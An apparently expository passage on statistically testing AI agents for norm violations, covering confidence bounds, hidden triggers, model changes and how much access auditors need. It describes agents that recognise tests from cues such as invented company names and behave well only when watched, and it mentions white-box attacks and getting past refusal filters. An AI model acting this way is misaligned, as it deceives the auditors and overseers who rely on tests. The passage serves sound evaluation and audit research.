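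Testers can also do without a model and simply count violations. Suppose the agent violates a norm in a fraction *q* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them contain no violation is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the violation rate *q* is 0.1%, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* = 3,000 runs is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make this even less likely. Testers who see no violation in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* runs without a violation, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

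| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible | Violations this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that commits no violations in 3,000 tests may still deploy a thousand unapproved releases in a million uses. That violation rate might be acceptable for a norm about the format of release notes, but not for one about erasing databases.

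This bound holds for any agent and needs no limit on the number of states. It also takes far fewer runs than measuring an arbitrary rate. Measuring such a rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million runs by Hoeffding's inequality, because the inequality also has to hold for rates near 50%, where results vary most between runs.

However, the calculation assumes that the testers recognise every violation. Ye and Steinhardt's cheaper judge found only about three quarters of the violators in two of their settings. If a judge misses a quarter of violations, 3,000 runs in which it finds none only put an upper bound of about 0.13% on the violation rate.

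The runs must also be independent. The company may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of the same ten requests than from the ten requests themselves. Testers also must not keep testing until they get a clean result. If a company tests 20 versions of an agent that each violate the norm in 0.1% of runs, on average one will pass all 3,000 of its tests by luck.

### When tests differ from use

The bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble it, because the violation rate depends on the inputs users send. If testers choose inputs at random for the agent with the eight-step trigger, the chance that any of 3,000 eight-step tests contains the trigger is 0.003%, so they will almost certainly record no violation. If ordinary users also sent random inputs, the low rate would be correct. But an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, making the violation rate 100%.

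The agent must also stay the same. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and an agent with a memory changes as it works. Any automaton, Markov chain or clean test record obtained before the change then describes only the earlier agent. Comparing new runs with the surrogate is a partial safeguard. ProbBBC does this during testing, where a run that the surrogate cannot produce immediately shows that the surrogate is wrong. The same check during use could reveal that the agent has changed, but only if the change shows up in its behaviour.

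A harder problem arises if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested, as the cheating cars did on the rollers. A language model could recognise a test from clues such as invented company names, an empty mailbox or tools with names like "tool_a". An agent might then violate a norm in 1% of real uses but never in a test that it recognises.

| Tests recognised | Tests that count (of 3,000) | Chance of no violation |
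|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | practically zero |
| 90% | 300 | 5% |
| 99% | 30 | 74% |

An agent that recognises 99% of the tests will probably pass all 3,000, even if it breaks the norm in real use ten times as often as the bound allows. Testers can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the agent recognised.

Yannakakis's talk covers the extreme case, in which the system chooses its responses to hide its faults. It treats testing as a game that the tester can win only with a strategy that exposes a fault however the system responds. Even deciding whether such a strategy exists can take exponential time. A learned agent is not necessarily this adversarial, but repeating tests to expose random faults gives no such assurance against a fault that appears only when the agent is unobserved.

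The company can make its tests more realistic by replaying real requests and diverting the agent's actions to a copy of the servers. It can also keep checking the agent after release, when there is no difference between test and use, but any violation it finds then will have already happened in actual use.

### How much access auditors need

These limits bear on a dispute about AI audits, in which outsiders examine a company's system for risks. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that the voluntary outside audits of leading systems had, as far as the public knew, mostly relied on black-box access. Auditors could send inputs and read outputs, and had little other information. The paper argues that they should get more:

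- *White-box access* lets auditors examine the model's parameters and internal computations and retrain it.
- *Outside-the-box access* gives them information about how the company built and tested the system, including its training data and internal test results.

Casper and colleagues argue, in part, that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, a point that Moore made precise. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and developers who know the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, the model may comply with the same request once someone gets around the filter.

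White-box access makes the search for violations more efficient. An auditor who has the parameters can often compute how a small change to the input would shift the model towards the forbidden output, and use this to choose the next input instead of guessing. Researchers computed attacks this way on models with public parameters, and some were among the most effective against the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors with white-box access can also retrain a model on a few harmful examples to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it was trained to refuse to use.

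Casper and colleagues also hope that internal evidence can support claims that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their political views. Test conversations can reveal flattery but can't rule it out. Showing that the model's internal states contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it does not adapt. But they acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

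Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's internals. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They take the risk of an auditor leaking the model more seriously, and suggest letting auditors either run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the parameters or work on site under confidentiality agreements. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends over 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, as a precedent for on-site work.

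*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit of a trained model should have at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, works for every kind of model, lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred, and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper then considers in which contexts auditors need more. Its argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

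However, it goes too far in saying that black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The audits only show how it behaved on the auditors' inputs and under their conditions. An agent that recognises the audit can behave differently afterwards.

The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. Black-box access is enough to prove that an agent has violated a norm, since this takes only one recorded violation. It is also enough to put a statistical limit on violations, if the tests resemble real use. Ruling out a hidden trigger takes more than black-box access, and even white-box access is not always enough. An auditor who has all the parameters of a large language model still has to turn them into a model that a checker can handle, and so far that works only for small networks or simple tasks.
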